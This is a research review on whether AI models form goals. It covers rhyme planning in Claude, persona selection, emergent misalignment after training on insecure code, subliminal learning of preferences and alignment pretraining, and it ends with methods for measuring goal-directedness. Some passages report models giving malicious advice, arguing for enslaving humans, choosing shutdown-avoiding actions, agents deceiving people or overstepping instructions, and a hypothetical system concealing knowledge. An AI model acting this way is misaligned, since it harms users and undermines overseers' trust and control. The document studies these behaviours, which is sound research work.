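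Anthropic researchers looked inside Claude 3.5 Haiku to see whether it plans rhymes in advance, and reported the results in March 2025 on the company's Transformer Circuits Thread. They gave it a first line about someone who saw a carrot and "had to grab it". At the line break, before the model had written any of the second line, they found internal activity that represented "rabbit" and "habit". The model normally ended the second line with "like a starving rabbit". When the researchers suppressed the activity for "rabbit", it ended with "a powerful habit". The planned word also affected the words leading up to it, such as "like". Changing this activity had an effect only when the researchers did it at the line break.

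The researchers then added the activity for "rabbit" or "green" at the line break in 25 other poems, and 70% of the time the model ended its line with the added word. After a first line ending in "light", for example, it wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green", which makes sense but doesn't rhyme. The model worked towards the added word even though that word no longer helped it rhyme. This resembles the agent that kept collecting keys after it had enough of them, although a strong enough intervention might override whatever else the model was doing.

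Other laboratories have since found signs of planned rhymes in open models, whose internal workings anyone can examine. *What's the plan?* (2026) reports them in 23 models with between 1 and 32 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a network. Two other studies found that planning depends on size. In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026), changing the activity representing a rhyme changed both the rhyme and the words leading up to it, but only in the larger models, with 8 to 14 billion parameters. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) found information about the coming rhyme concentrated around the end of the first line in larger models. In ordinary text, information about a later word faded with distance, so models may plan mainly when the kind of text requires it.

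This planning is probably the clearest example of a model learning something from text that the text doesn't show. A printed couplet contains the words but not the poet's planning, and a network that plans can predict the words better. However, Claude 3.5 Haiku also had training beyond text prediction, so we can't be sure that prediction alone was enough. The plans also cover only a line of verse, which is much less than a plan to fly home on Sunday covers.

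### Selecting a character

In *The Persona Selection Model* (February 2026), Marks, Lindsey and Olah of Anthropic make the idea that models play characters more precise. They propose that pretraining teaches a model to simulate a wide range of characters, and that further training selects and refines one of them, which they call the Assistant. They think we should be wary of attributing goals to the network, but that it makes as much sense to talk about the Assistant's goals as about those of a character in a novel. A shorter statement from Anthropic, also titled *The persona selection model*, adds that the company would not know how to train an assistant that was not human-like.

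One of their examples shows how a character's goal can come from the text a model was trained on. They began Claude Opus 4's private reasoning with a sentence about being careful not to reveal its secret goal, then let the model continue. It wrote that the goal was making paperclips. Its further training probably didn't encourage this, but paperclips are a stock example in writing about AI that takes over the world. The example does not show that the model already had a secret goal, because the researchers' opening prompted it to supply one.

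The account also predicts that if developers train a model to give a certain response, the Assistant will become more like the sort of character who would respond that way, across contexts.

### Bad code and bad characters

This would explain a surprising result from 2025. Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests answered with code that contained security holes. The model then began to give malicious advice about other subjects and to argue for enslaving humans. They called this emergent misalignment. As *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) notes, it did not happen when the code was secure, or when the request made clear that the insecure code was for teaching. The second comparison is more informative because the code was still insecure. Someone who quietly puts a hole in another person's program is probably careless or malicious, unlike a teacher who supplies an example.

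Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI found the same effect in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) when they trained models on bad advice about health, law, money and other subjects. One model trained on incorrect advice about car maintenance suggested robbing a bank when asked for quick ways to make money. The team looked for patterns of internal activity that had become stronger in the misaligned models. One, which they called the "toxic persona", is also active on quotations from morally questionable characters in ordinary text. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it made the misaligned models behave better. So the model seems to have already had a representation of such characters, which training on bad answers made more active.

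*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment with four open models and three topics. Each trained model answered eight questions 30 times. Between 17% and 35% of the answers were misaligned, compared with less than 0.5% after training on good answers about the same topics.

Vetter and colleagues also tested whether text written by people could make models misaligned. From a million web documents, they picked those that most strongly activated the harmful patterns. Many were stories about villains and domination. Training on these documents did not reliably make the models misaligned, but training on questions and answers that a language model wrote from the same content did change their behaviour. This makes sense if models treat a story as evidence about its villain but a villainous answer as evidence about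 the Assistant. Vetter and colleagues caution that the way language models phrase text may also play a part.

Not every misaligned answer is a sign of a malicious character, though. *Position* (2026), a paper that calls for stronger evidence in this field, reports misaligned answers from models trained on harmless preferences. Of the coherent answers, 54 of 918 (5.9%) counted as misaligned when models were trained on aesthetic preferences, and 47 of 1,039 (4.5%) did when they were trained on a taste for toilet humour and the like. Another team had found a rate of 4% in models trained on insecure code. Low rates may therefore only show that unusual training disturbs a model, but this would not explain the much higher rates that Vetter's team found, or why their comparison models hardly ever gave such answers.

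It is also unclear how much these results concern goals. The experiments mostly count single answers that another model judged harmful. A model that writes about ruling the world may do nothing to bring it about. Wang and colleagues also found that 200 examples of good behaviour were enough to undo the effect of training on insecure code. As with the agent that ran past the coin, training changed behaviour well beyond what the trainers intended, but we cannot tell from this what outcome, if any, the model was pursuing.

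### A preference hidden in numbers

Models can even pick up a preference from text unrelated to it. Cloud and colleagues reported this in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) describes the usual procedure. Researchers tell a "teacher" model that it loves owls, then have it continue sequences of numbers. They train a "student", which starts from the same model as the teacher, to produce the same numbers. Afterwards the student often names owls when asked about animals, and brings them up in answers to everyday questions.

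The children who came to want plastic discs had seen another child get them, but the student was trained only on numbers, so it cannot have inferred, as a reader would, that anyone liked owls. More probably, because the two models start out the same, learning to produce the teacher's numbers also moves the student's internal settings towards the teacher's. If so, imitation can pass on a preference even when the learner has no idea what the one it imitates wanted.

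The effect is fragile, however. Cloud's team found it reliably in GPT-4o and the GPT-4.1 models, and researchers have found it in a few small open models. But *Subliminal Steering* (2026) reported a meaningful effect in only one of the four models it tested, and none for a more complex idea, that AI is superior to humans. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) attributes the effect to LoRA, a training method that saves compute by adjusting only a small set of added parameters. And when a student model names the owl as its favourite animal, that does not show that it would do anything for the sake of owls.

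### What models read about AI

If further training selects a character that is an AI, what people have written about AI could influence how that character behaves. To test this, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, trained four versions of a 6.9-billion-parameter model from scratch. One learned from ordinary web text, and another from the same text with most discussion of AI removed. For the other two, the researchers added invented documents about AI systems in difficult situations. The AI systems behaved badly in the documents for one model and well in those for the other. The added documents included news articles, research papers and science fiction, and accounted for about 1% of the training text.

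They then told each model that it was an AI and gave it 4,174 questions, each with a choice between a good action and a bad one. The bad action was always tempting, for example because it would help the AI avoid being shut down. The table shows how often each version chose the bad action before any further training.

| Text about AI in pretraining | Questions that the added documents covered | Other questions |
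|---|---|---|
| Ordinary amount | 45% | 40% |
| Mostly removed | 31% | 22% |
| Added documents about bad behaviour | 51% | 40% |
| Added documents about good behaviour | 9% | 6% |

The documents about good behaviour made a large difference, even on questions they did not cover. This is strong evidence that a model can learn how to act as an AI from descriptions of AI, without any reward. The evidence that bad examples make models worse is weaker. A model that chose at random would pick the bad action half the time, so the rise from 45% to 51% might only mean that the trained model had become less able to tell which answer to give. The rate did not rise on the other questions. The improvement after removing text about AI is harder to dismiss. But the researchers could train each version only once, so some of the differences may be due to chance.

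Tice and colleagues then gave all four versions the same further training, but pretraining still affected their behaviour. With instructions to be helpful, honest and harmless, the version that had read about well-behaved AI chose the bad action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the version trained on ordinary text. Unexpectedly, the version that had read more about badly behaved AI did slightly better than the ordinary one, perhaps because bad behaviour is easier to train out of a model that represents it clearly. These were small models answering multiple-choice questions, and their further training did not include the large-scale reinforcement learning that leading companies now use.

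### Before and after further training

Comparing a finished assistant with its base model, which has only been through pretraining, is a more direct way to separate what comes from the text. Marks and colleagues did this with a coin toss. They wrote a message in which a user promises to set one task if the coin lands heads and another if it lands tails. Claude Sonnet 4.5 tends to prefer one of the tasks, such as a probability problem, and tends to avoid the other, such as working out how to poison a city's water. The message stopped just before the result, and the model had to continue it.

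In that example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote "heads", which led to the probability problem, 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. The researchers made 50 versions with different tasks and swapped which side of the coin led to which task. The finished model still favoured the side that led to the preferred task, while the base model generally gave each side about a 50% chance, so further training must have produced the bias. The bias also affected what the model wrote in the user's voice, although the preference was supposed to belong to the Assistant.

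But further training includes both imitation and reinforcement, and this comparison doesn't separate them. The OpenAI team came closer by training the model o3-mini with reinforcement learning alone. A grader scored the model's own answers and rewarded insecure code or bad advice, so the model had no bad answers to copy. It still became broadly misaligned. In its written reasoning, it sometimes referred to itself as another character, such as a "bad boy". A single score contains far too little information to describe such a character, so pretraining had probably supplied the character and the reward made it more likely to appear.

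Reinforcement learning can also produce purposeful behaviour with no text, as it did in programs that learned chess and Go without studying human games. As developers use more of it, an assistant's goals may come less from characters in text. Marks and his co-authors expect that this could happen, but did not notice their account becoming less accurate during 2025, when developers greatly expanded this kind of training.

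### Are these goals?

The main argument for calling these states goals is that they do much of what goals do. A planned rhyme represents an outcome and shapes the steps that lead to it. Anyone who assumes that an assistant wants to avoid harmful tasks can predict how it will behave in new situations, even one as strange as the coin toss, and Dennett's definition requires only that. Whether an agent is playing a part also matters less once it can send emails or run programs, and Shanahan's team accept that the distinction then starts to look moot.

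People who investigate the behaviour of AI agents already explain it by goals. METR (2026), a group that evaluates AI models, reported in June that agents often deceived people or overstepped their instructions to complete hard tasks, but that it knew of no agent that had done anything egregious to gain long-term power outside artificial scenarios. In METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), investigators concluded from agents' messages and reasoning that agents that attacked another company during a test were mainly trying to understand the scoring system, not to steal answers. The messages and reasoning are good evidence of what the agents were working towards, but weaker evidence of whether they valued it for its own sake.

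The main argument against the idea that language models acquire goals by imitating text is that their apparent goals depend heavily on context. The same network will write as a doctor or a murderer depending on the prompt, and a base model does not seem to favour either. Even a model trained as an assistant can stop acting like one outside a conversation. When researchers gave Claude Opus 4.6 a request for a poem about cats without the usual dialogue formatting, it treated the request as part of a computer file and wrote the rest of the file. One would expect a model with a standing goal of helping people to write the poem.

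A system could also pursue something that none of its characters wants. Marks and his co-authors imagine a model that can play Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020. Its developers train it to answer questions well but to deny knowing anything about the 2024 Olympics. It might learn to answer as Alice until someone mentions those Olympics, then switch to Bob. An investigator looking for a dishonest character would not find one, because neither would be lying, but the system as a whole would still conceal what it knows about the Olympics.

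Outcome devaluation would not settle whether a model has a goal or only plays someone who does. If a character works to earn money and the money becomes worthless, a model that plays the part well will have the character stop working. Changing the character while keeping the outcome the same would be more informative. If the model still steered towards that outcome when it wrote as someone with no reason to want it, the goal would be hard to attribute to the character. The coin toss is a limited version of this test, because the user had no stated reason to prefer heads. But the model may just have carried one of the Assistant's habits over into the user's message, and it had to choose only a single word.

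## How can a simulation show that a goal has emerged?

In a simulation, researchers can record everything an agent does and every number it computes, but they still have to decide what counts as evidence of a goal. Some measure how well a supposed goal predicts the agent's behaviour. Others check whether the agent does as well as its abilities allow, or look inside it for a map and a plan.

### A mouse and some cheese

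In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) turned Dennett's idea that a goal is a useful prediction into a numerical measure. In their example, a mouse can tell whether cheese is to its left or right, and then moves left or right. If it always moves towards the cheese, assuming that it wants cheese predicts its behaviour perfectly. If it does so only half the time, that assumption predicts its behaviour no better than a coin toss.

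For the cases in between, the researchers imagine a mouse that gets a utility (another word for reward) of 1 if it reaches the cheese and −1 if it does not. It picks each direction with a probability proportional to

e^(β × utility),

where β is how consistently it pursues the cheese. They choose the β that best predicts the real mouse's moves, then calculate how much better this prediction is than a random guess:

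score = the highest value, over all β, of the average of [ln π_β(action | situation) − ln(1/number of actions)].

Here π_β is the probability that the imagined mouse would do what the real one did. The researchers call the score maximum entropy goal-directedness. The imagined mouse follows the most random of all the policies that reach the cheese equally often, so the method assumes as little as possible about how the mouse chooses.

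If the real mouse goes to the cheese 80% of the time, the best prediction also says 80%, which requires a β of ln 2. The score is

0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2 − ln 0.5 = −0.50 + 0.69 = 0.19.

The score is measured in nats, units of information based on natural logarithms. A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0 + 0.69 = 0.69, and one that goes there half the time scores −0.69 + 0.69 = 0.

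A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69, because β can be negative. MacDermott and colleagues accept this because they want to measure how unlikely it is that the mouse's results are an accident. They suggest making the score negative if the mouse does worse than chance.

The method can also search for the utility function, or goal, that best fits an agent's behaviour. In one test, an agent crossed a small grid to a target while wind pushed it towards a cliff. When the researchers enlarged the target from one square to up to four, an agent that behaved optimally scored lower for reaching it, because a larger target is easier to hit by luck. But the agent went to the nearest target squares, so the narrower goal of reaching only those squares still got a high score. The best-fitting goal therefore differed from the one the researchers had used to produce the behaviour.

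A mouse that turns towards the smell of cheese out of habit would also score 0.69. The score also doesn't distinguish ends from means. MacDermott and colleagues prove that if an agent can affect X only through Y, its score for Y is at least as high as its score for X. Suppose an agent turns on a light only because the light brings food, and it has no other way to get food. Its score for the light will be at least as high as its score for the food, so a high score for the light does not show that the light has become an end.

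To tell these cases apart, researchers have to change the agent's situation. Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2023) define an agent as, roughly, a system that would change its policy if its actions affected the world differently. DeepMind (2022) presents this as an experimental test for agents. The chicks did badly on a test of this kind, because they kept chasing a food cup they could reach only by backing away. But an agent that acts from habit would eventually pass if it had time to learn a new habit, so the test has to come before the agent can relearn, as in outcome devaluation.

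### Unable or unwilling?

An agent may fail to reach an outcome because it does not pursue it or because it doesn't know how. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, separate the two by comparing a model's results with the best it could do with the abilities it has:

(actual result − random result) / (best result with its abilities − random result).

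A score of 1 means the model fully used its abilities, even if its result was poor, and 0 means it did no better than chance.

In one of their tasks, a language model is given three to five blocks and has to build the tallest tower it can from two of them. The blocks are between 5 and 10 cm high, and the model can measure each one as often as it likes, but every measurement has a random error of about 10%. To find out how well the model can measure, the researchers first ask it only to estimate a block's height. They then simulate a builder who makes errors of the same size and always picks the two blocks that seem tallest. Suppose the simulated builder's towers average 17 cm, the model's average 16 cm, and towers of two randomly picked blocks average 15 cm. The model then scores (16 − 15)/(17 − 15), or 0.5.

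Most of the eight models tested in the spring of 2025 scored below 1. Every model took fewer measurements per block when it had to build something than when it only had to report a height. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured five blocks once each, wrote that it should probably measure them again, and continued without doing so. In another task, models had to build two towers of similar height while the program sometimes replaced their actions with random ones or showed them irrelevant text from Wikipedia. None did this perfectly, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came close to using their full abilities. GPT-4o built very well when that was its only task, but did no better than the others at the whole task, so it scored lower. Telling a model to "really go for it" helped somewhat.

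These models are now old, but the method is still useful. It depends on the assumption that models try harder at short tasks than at long ones, and it measures only how fully a model pursues the goal in its instructions. Everitt and colleagues point out that training may also have taught models to finish quickly, which conflicts with measuring carefully. An apparently weak goal may therefore be a compromise between two goals, and the score can't show the second.

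### A map, a plan and a useless key

In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied both the behaviour and the internals of an open model, GPT-OSS-20B. The model received the whole of a grid as text, between 7 and 15 squares wide, and had to navigate to a goal square. It made more mistakes on larger grids with more walls, but did equally well when the researchers rotated or reflected a grid or swapped the start and the goal.

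The researchers then added a key. When a locked door blocked the way, the model always fetched the key and reached the goal. When there was no door, it still picked up the useless key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wrong moves took it towards the key. When two routes were equally short and only one had a key, it picked up the key 67.3% of the time. The researchers suspect that the model had learned from text about games that keys lead to progress. The agent described earlier also kept collecting keys after it had enough to open every chest, but nobody had rewarded GPT-OSS-20B for collecting keys in these grids. The model may have had some interest in keys, or just a habit of moving towards them.

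To find out what information about each grid the model encoded, the team trained probes to predict the content of every square from the model's internal activity. The best probe was right about 70% of the time, compared with about 39% for a simpler, linear probe. The best probe often marked several squares around the goal as the goal, but its top prediction was on average less than two steps from the actual goal, even on the largest grids.

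A model with an inaccurate map could make a move that is wrong on the real grid but right on its map. Arghal and colleagues therefore worked out the best moves on the maps they had decoded. On average, 57.9% of the moves that were mistakes on the real grid would have been right on the decoded one. This is suggestive, but on an open grid often two of the four moves are good, so a wrong move can match an inaccurate map by chance. Overall, the decoded maps also predicted the model's moves slightly worse than the real grids did (82.5% compared with about 87%). Their predictions improved when the researchers considered several possible locations for the model and the goal, but this also makes it easier for any move to count as right.

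The probes could also read some of the model's plans. A probe could predict the model's first move 41.5% of the time before the model had written out its reasoning, and 66.5% of the time afterwards. But the map was harder to read after the reasoning. Predictions of five or more moves in a row were rarely right, and they too were worse after the reasoning. The model may discard information about the map and its later moves once it has settled on its next step.

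We still don't know whether GPT-OSS-20B uses the information the probes detect. When the researchers altered its internal activity, its choices changed only if they altered every layer at once. In the Sokoban network, altering a single layer was usually enough. The evidence that GPT-OSS-20B acts on an internal plan is therefore weaker. Its goal also came from the prompt, so the study shows how a model might represent a goal, not how one emerges.

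### Is there anything to measure?

In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue that no such measure can be objective. In their view, a score shows only how well a researcher's description fits a system. Several of their objections use MacDermott's mouse example.

Suppose there is no cheese in the maze. Every path is then equally good for getting cheese, so the formula gives a score of 0 both to a mouse that is desperately searching and to one that is wandering. MacDermott and colleagues have a good reply, which is that their score measures evidence, and a lack of evidence does not mean a lack of goals. The researcher can add cheese and try again.

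A harder problem is how finely to describe the goal. The mouse might want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or any food, and it might want it now or later. Its behaviour may fit all of these descriptions, and we could keep adding conditions forever. The agent that went to the nearest target squares shows that this is a real problem for the method. But two descriptions usually imply different behaviour in some situation that we can simulate. If we replace the cheese with bread, a mouse that wants food should still go there. Such tests will never completely describe what the mouse wants, but an experimenter usually needs to decide only between a few possibilities.

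Rajcic and Søgaard also imagine two mice competing for the same cheese. If one turns away, the other must work out whether the first is bluffing or has a poor sense of smell. The answer depends on what the first mouse expects the second to do. The standard method assumes a single agent in surroundings that do not respond to its plans, and methods that allow for several agents soon need an impractical amount of computation. In a simulation, we can avoid this by replacing one mouse with a recording and measuring only the other. This works well for studying what an agent learns by watching, but it leaves out goals that exist only because two agents keep responding to each other.

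They doubt that probes can help either, because two systems might pursue the same goal in completely different ways. They trained up to 1,000 simple networks, each on one of two tasks, but did no better than chance at telling from a network's settings which task it had learned. But these networks only sorted points into categories, so they had no outcomes to pursue. The Sokoban researchers also studied activity inside one network while it was playing, which is much easier than finding a pattern that all networks share. A stronger argument is that a goal may lie partly outside the agent. A mouse could live on cheese by looking only for something yellow, and a probe would then find "yellow" rather than "cheese".

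Rajcic and Søgaard propose that researchers instead put several agents in a realistic simulation and study how goal-directed behaviour develops as they interact. The researchers would look for features such as persistence, without assuming that the agents have goals inside them. This seems a good way to discover behaviour that nobody thought to test for. But to call an agent persistent, we have to say what it persists in, which again raises the problem of how finely to describe it. Rajcic and Søgaard accept that measures of goal-directedness can be useful if researchers state their assumptions, so the practical disagreement is smaller than their title suggests.

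### Instincts in a toy world

In 2022, three people from Hamburg started a project called aintelope to test Byrnes's theory of innate drives. They planned to give simulated agents simple instincts and see whether complex behaviour developed, first in single agents and then in groups. They hoped the agents would come to act as if they valued honesty or altruism. The team soon had a toy world, a basic learning agent and a list of more than 60 candidate instincts.

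Progress was slow, partly because the work relied on volunteers until September 2023. One of the founders says in an interview, *Humans of AI Safety with Gunnar Zarncke*, that it began as a side project of about ten hours a week. *aintelope project update*, a report from early 2024, mentions experiments on fast learning and work on agents with several instincts, but gives no results.

One member of the team, Pihlakas, has since published a set of tests for other researchers' agents, partly funded through aintelope. *From Homeostasis to Resource Sharing* (Pihlakas, 2024) put agents in a small grid with food. When more food was always better, the best learning agents scored almost 20 points, matching a program with hand-written rules. In another version, agents lost points for having too little or too much food. When the layout changed each round, every learning agent scored between −90 and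 −93, about the same as an agent that moved at random, while the hand-written rules scored 8.2. Standard learning methods therefore seem to struggle with an appetite that should stop when satisfied, a basic feature of many instincts.

Another version had two agents and one piece of food that only one of them could eat at a time. An agent got points whenever it let the other eat. This tests whether agents can learn to share when they get points for it, but a test of Byrnes's theory would need agents that come to share because of some simpler drive.

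*Unsupervised Agent Discovery* (2025), by Aintelope's founder Gunnar Zarncke, describes a program for finding agents in a simulation. The program receives unlabelled numbers from the simulation and looks for groups of variables that interact with the rest only through a few inputs and outputs. In simple simulations, it found some agents but merged those that interacted or shared resources. It also grouped several solar panels that responded identically to the sun into one agent. Zarncke suggests using inverse reinforcement learning to infer each agent's goals, but has not yet built that part. According to the Foresight Institute's profile *Gunnar Zarncke*, this work continued in 2026.

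None of these publications tests whether an approval instinct can make an agent want something new. A small simulation could test this, as well as Rigoli's rival proposal that seeing someone else pursue a thing is enough to make an agent want it.

### Designing the experiment

Rigoli gives the example of an animal that watches another press a lever to turn on a light. In a hypothetical experiment based on this example, the observer is a neural network with a memory. Researchers first train 20 such networks, each from a different random start, in thousands of small worlds where other agents pursue various objects. These networks get rewards only for eating food. In most of the worlds, whatever the others pursue leads to food, so pursuing it too usually brings a reward. Another 20 networks get the same training plus a small reward whenever another agent signals approval. The researchers then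 fix all the networks' connections, so that during the experiment a network can learn only by remembering what happens.

The experiment begins with the observer alone in a room with two chains. One turns on a light, and the other sounds a tone. Neither has ever led to anything else. The observer explores until it rarely pulls either chain and has no preference between them.

It then watches another agent, the model, through a window. The model presses a lever 20 times. Each time, the light comes on and the model gets food from a hatch. The tone also sounds 20 times, so that the observer does not prefer the light just because it is more familiar. The observer cannot act while it watches.

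A comparison group sees the same lights and tones, and sees the model get just as much food, but the lever moves by itself while the model stands elsewhere. If observers start to want the light because they saw it come before food, or because they got no food themselves, this should happen in both groups. If they have to see someone pursue the light, only the group that sees the model move the lever should start to want it.

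The model and the lever then disappear, and the observer is alone with the chains again. The researchers save its state, make 40 copies, and let each copy pull one chain. Because each copy chooses only once, it can't learn from the result. Habit is also an unlikely explanation, because any value the observer had stored for pulling the light chain dates from before it saw the model. To prefer that chain, it has to combine what it has learned about the chain with the value it now gives the light.

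Next, the researchers return to the saved state and let the observer discover that the hatch is empty and permanently sealed. They keep the light out of view meanwhile so that the observer cannot get bored with it. To check that the observer no longer expects food, they see whether it still waits at the hatch. Then they make another 40 copies and repeat the choice.

An observer that wants approval might still choose the light, because it could imagine the approval. A third test therefore also shows the observer the model turning its back on another agent that has just switched on a light. The observer then chooses alone, as before. A separate test shows some copies of the observer that the lever no longer does anything, then offers them only the lever. An observer that imitates automatically should press it anyway.

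Before testing the networks, the researchers should try the experiment on four simple programs whose motives they know. Suppose each program picks a chain with a probability proportional to e^(value), and the tone is worth 0. The first program just copies movements, so the light is worth 0 to it as well. The second believes that the light brings food half the time and values food at 4, which makes the light worth 2 as a means. The third expects approval worth 2 for turning on the light, or disapproval worth −2 once it has seen the model object. The fourth has come to value the light itself at 2. A value of 2 means that a program picks the light chain

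e² / (e² + 1) = 88%

of the time. The table shows how often each program should pick the light chain, and whether it should press the useless lever.

| Explanation | Presses a useless lever | Light leads to food | Hatch sealed | Hatch sealed and model objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic copying | Yes | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Learning a means | No | 88% | 50% | 50% |
| Wish for approval | Perhaps | 88% | 88% | 12% |
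| New end | No | 88% | 88% | 88% |

The first test with the chains cannot separate the last three explanations. All three programs score 0.33 for the light under MacDermott's measure. After the researchers seal the hatch, the program that wanted the light as a means drops to 0, and the other two stay at 0.33. When the model objects, the program that wants approval turns on the light only 12% of the time, but its score is still 0.33 because the original measure does not distinguish seeking the light from avoiding it. The researchers would need the version of the measure with a minus sign to show that this program now avoids the light.

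Real networks will probably give less tidy results. If a network's preference for the light fell from 88% to 70% after the researchers sealed the hatch, it might have wanted the light partly as a means and partly as an end. If it chose the light 50% of the time throughout, it could have forgotten which chain does what. To check this, the researchers could follow Everitt's method of separating ability from willingness and end the experiment by giving the network food for turning on the light. If it still picked the wrong chain half the time, the earlier results would not show what it wanted.

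Even a network that chose the light in every test might be pursuing whatever the model pursues, rather than the light itself. To test this, the researchers could show it the model giving up on the light and working for the tone. If the network also switched to the tone, it had probably chosen the light as a means of doing what the model does.

If networks in both training groups came to treat the light as an end, a reward for approval would not be necessary, which would support Rigoli. If only those trained with rewards for approval did so, that would support Byrnes. Either result would depend heavily on the training, because it taught the networks that other agents usually pursue things worth having. The researchers should therefore train another group in worlds where what others pursue is useless to the observer. If those networks did not adopt other agents' ends, the tendency to adopt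 them would depend on how often doing so had been useful.

### What the result would mean for children

A positive result would show that a learner can come to want something for its own sake after seeing someone else pursue it, even if nobody has rewarded the learner for getting it. This would answer the objection that such a process is impossible or needs a special drive for approval. It would not show that children learn this way, because a network, like the simulated babies that controlled a mobile, could behave as children do for different reasons. We would also learn little about children from a negative result, since the networks might just have been too simple or had the wrong training.

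The experiment would be harder to run with children. A four-year-old has seen many lights, and may suspect that a sealed hatch will open again or that an adult is watching from the next room. Researchers also can't copy a child, so they would need a different group of children for each test. If 88% of children chose the light in one group and 50% in another, as in the table, about 22 children per group would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If only 65% chose it in the first group, researchers would need about 170 children per group, far more than took part in the experiments with plastic discs.
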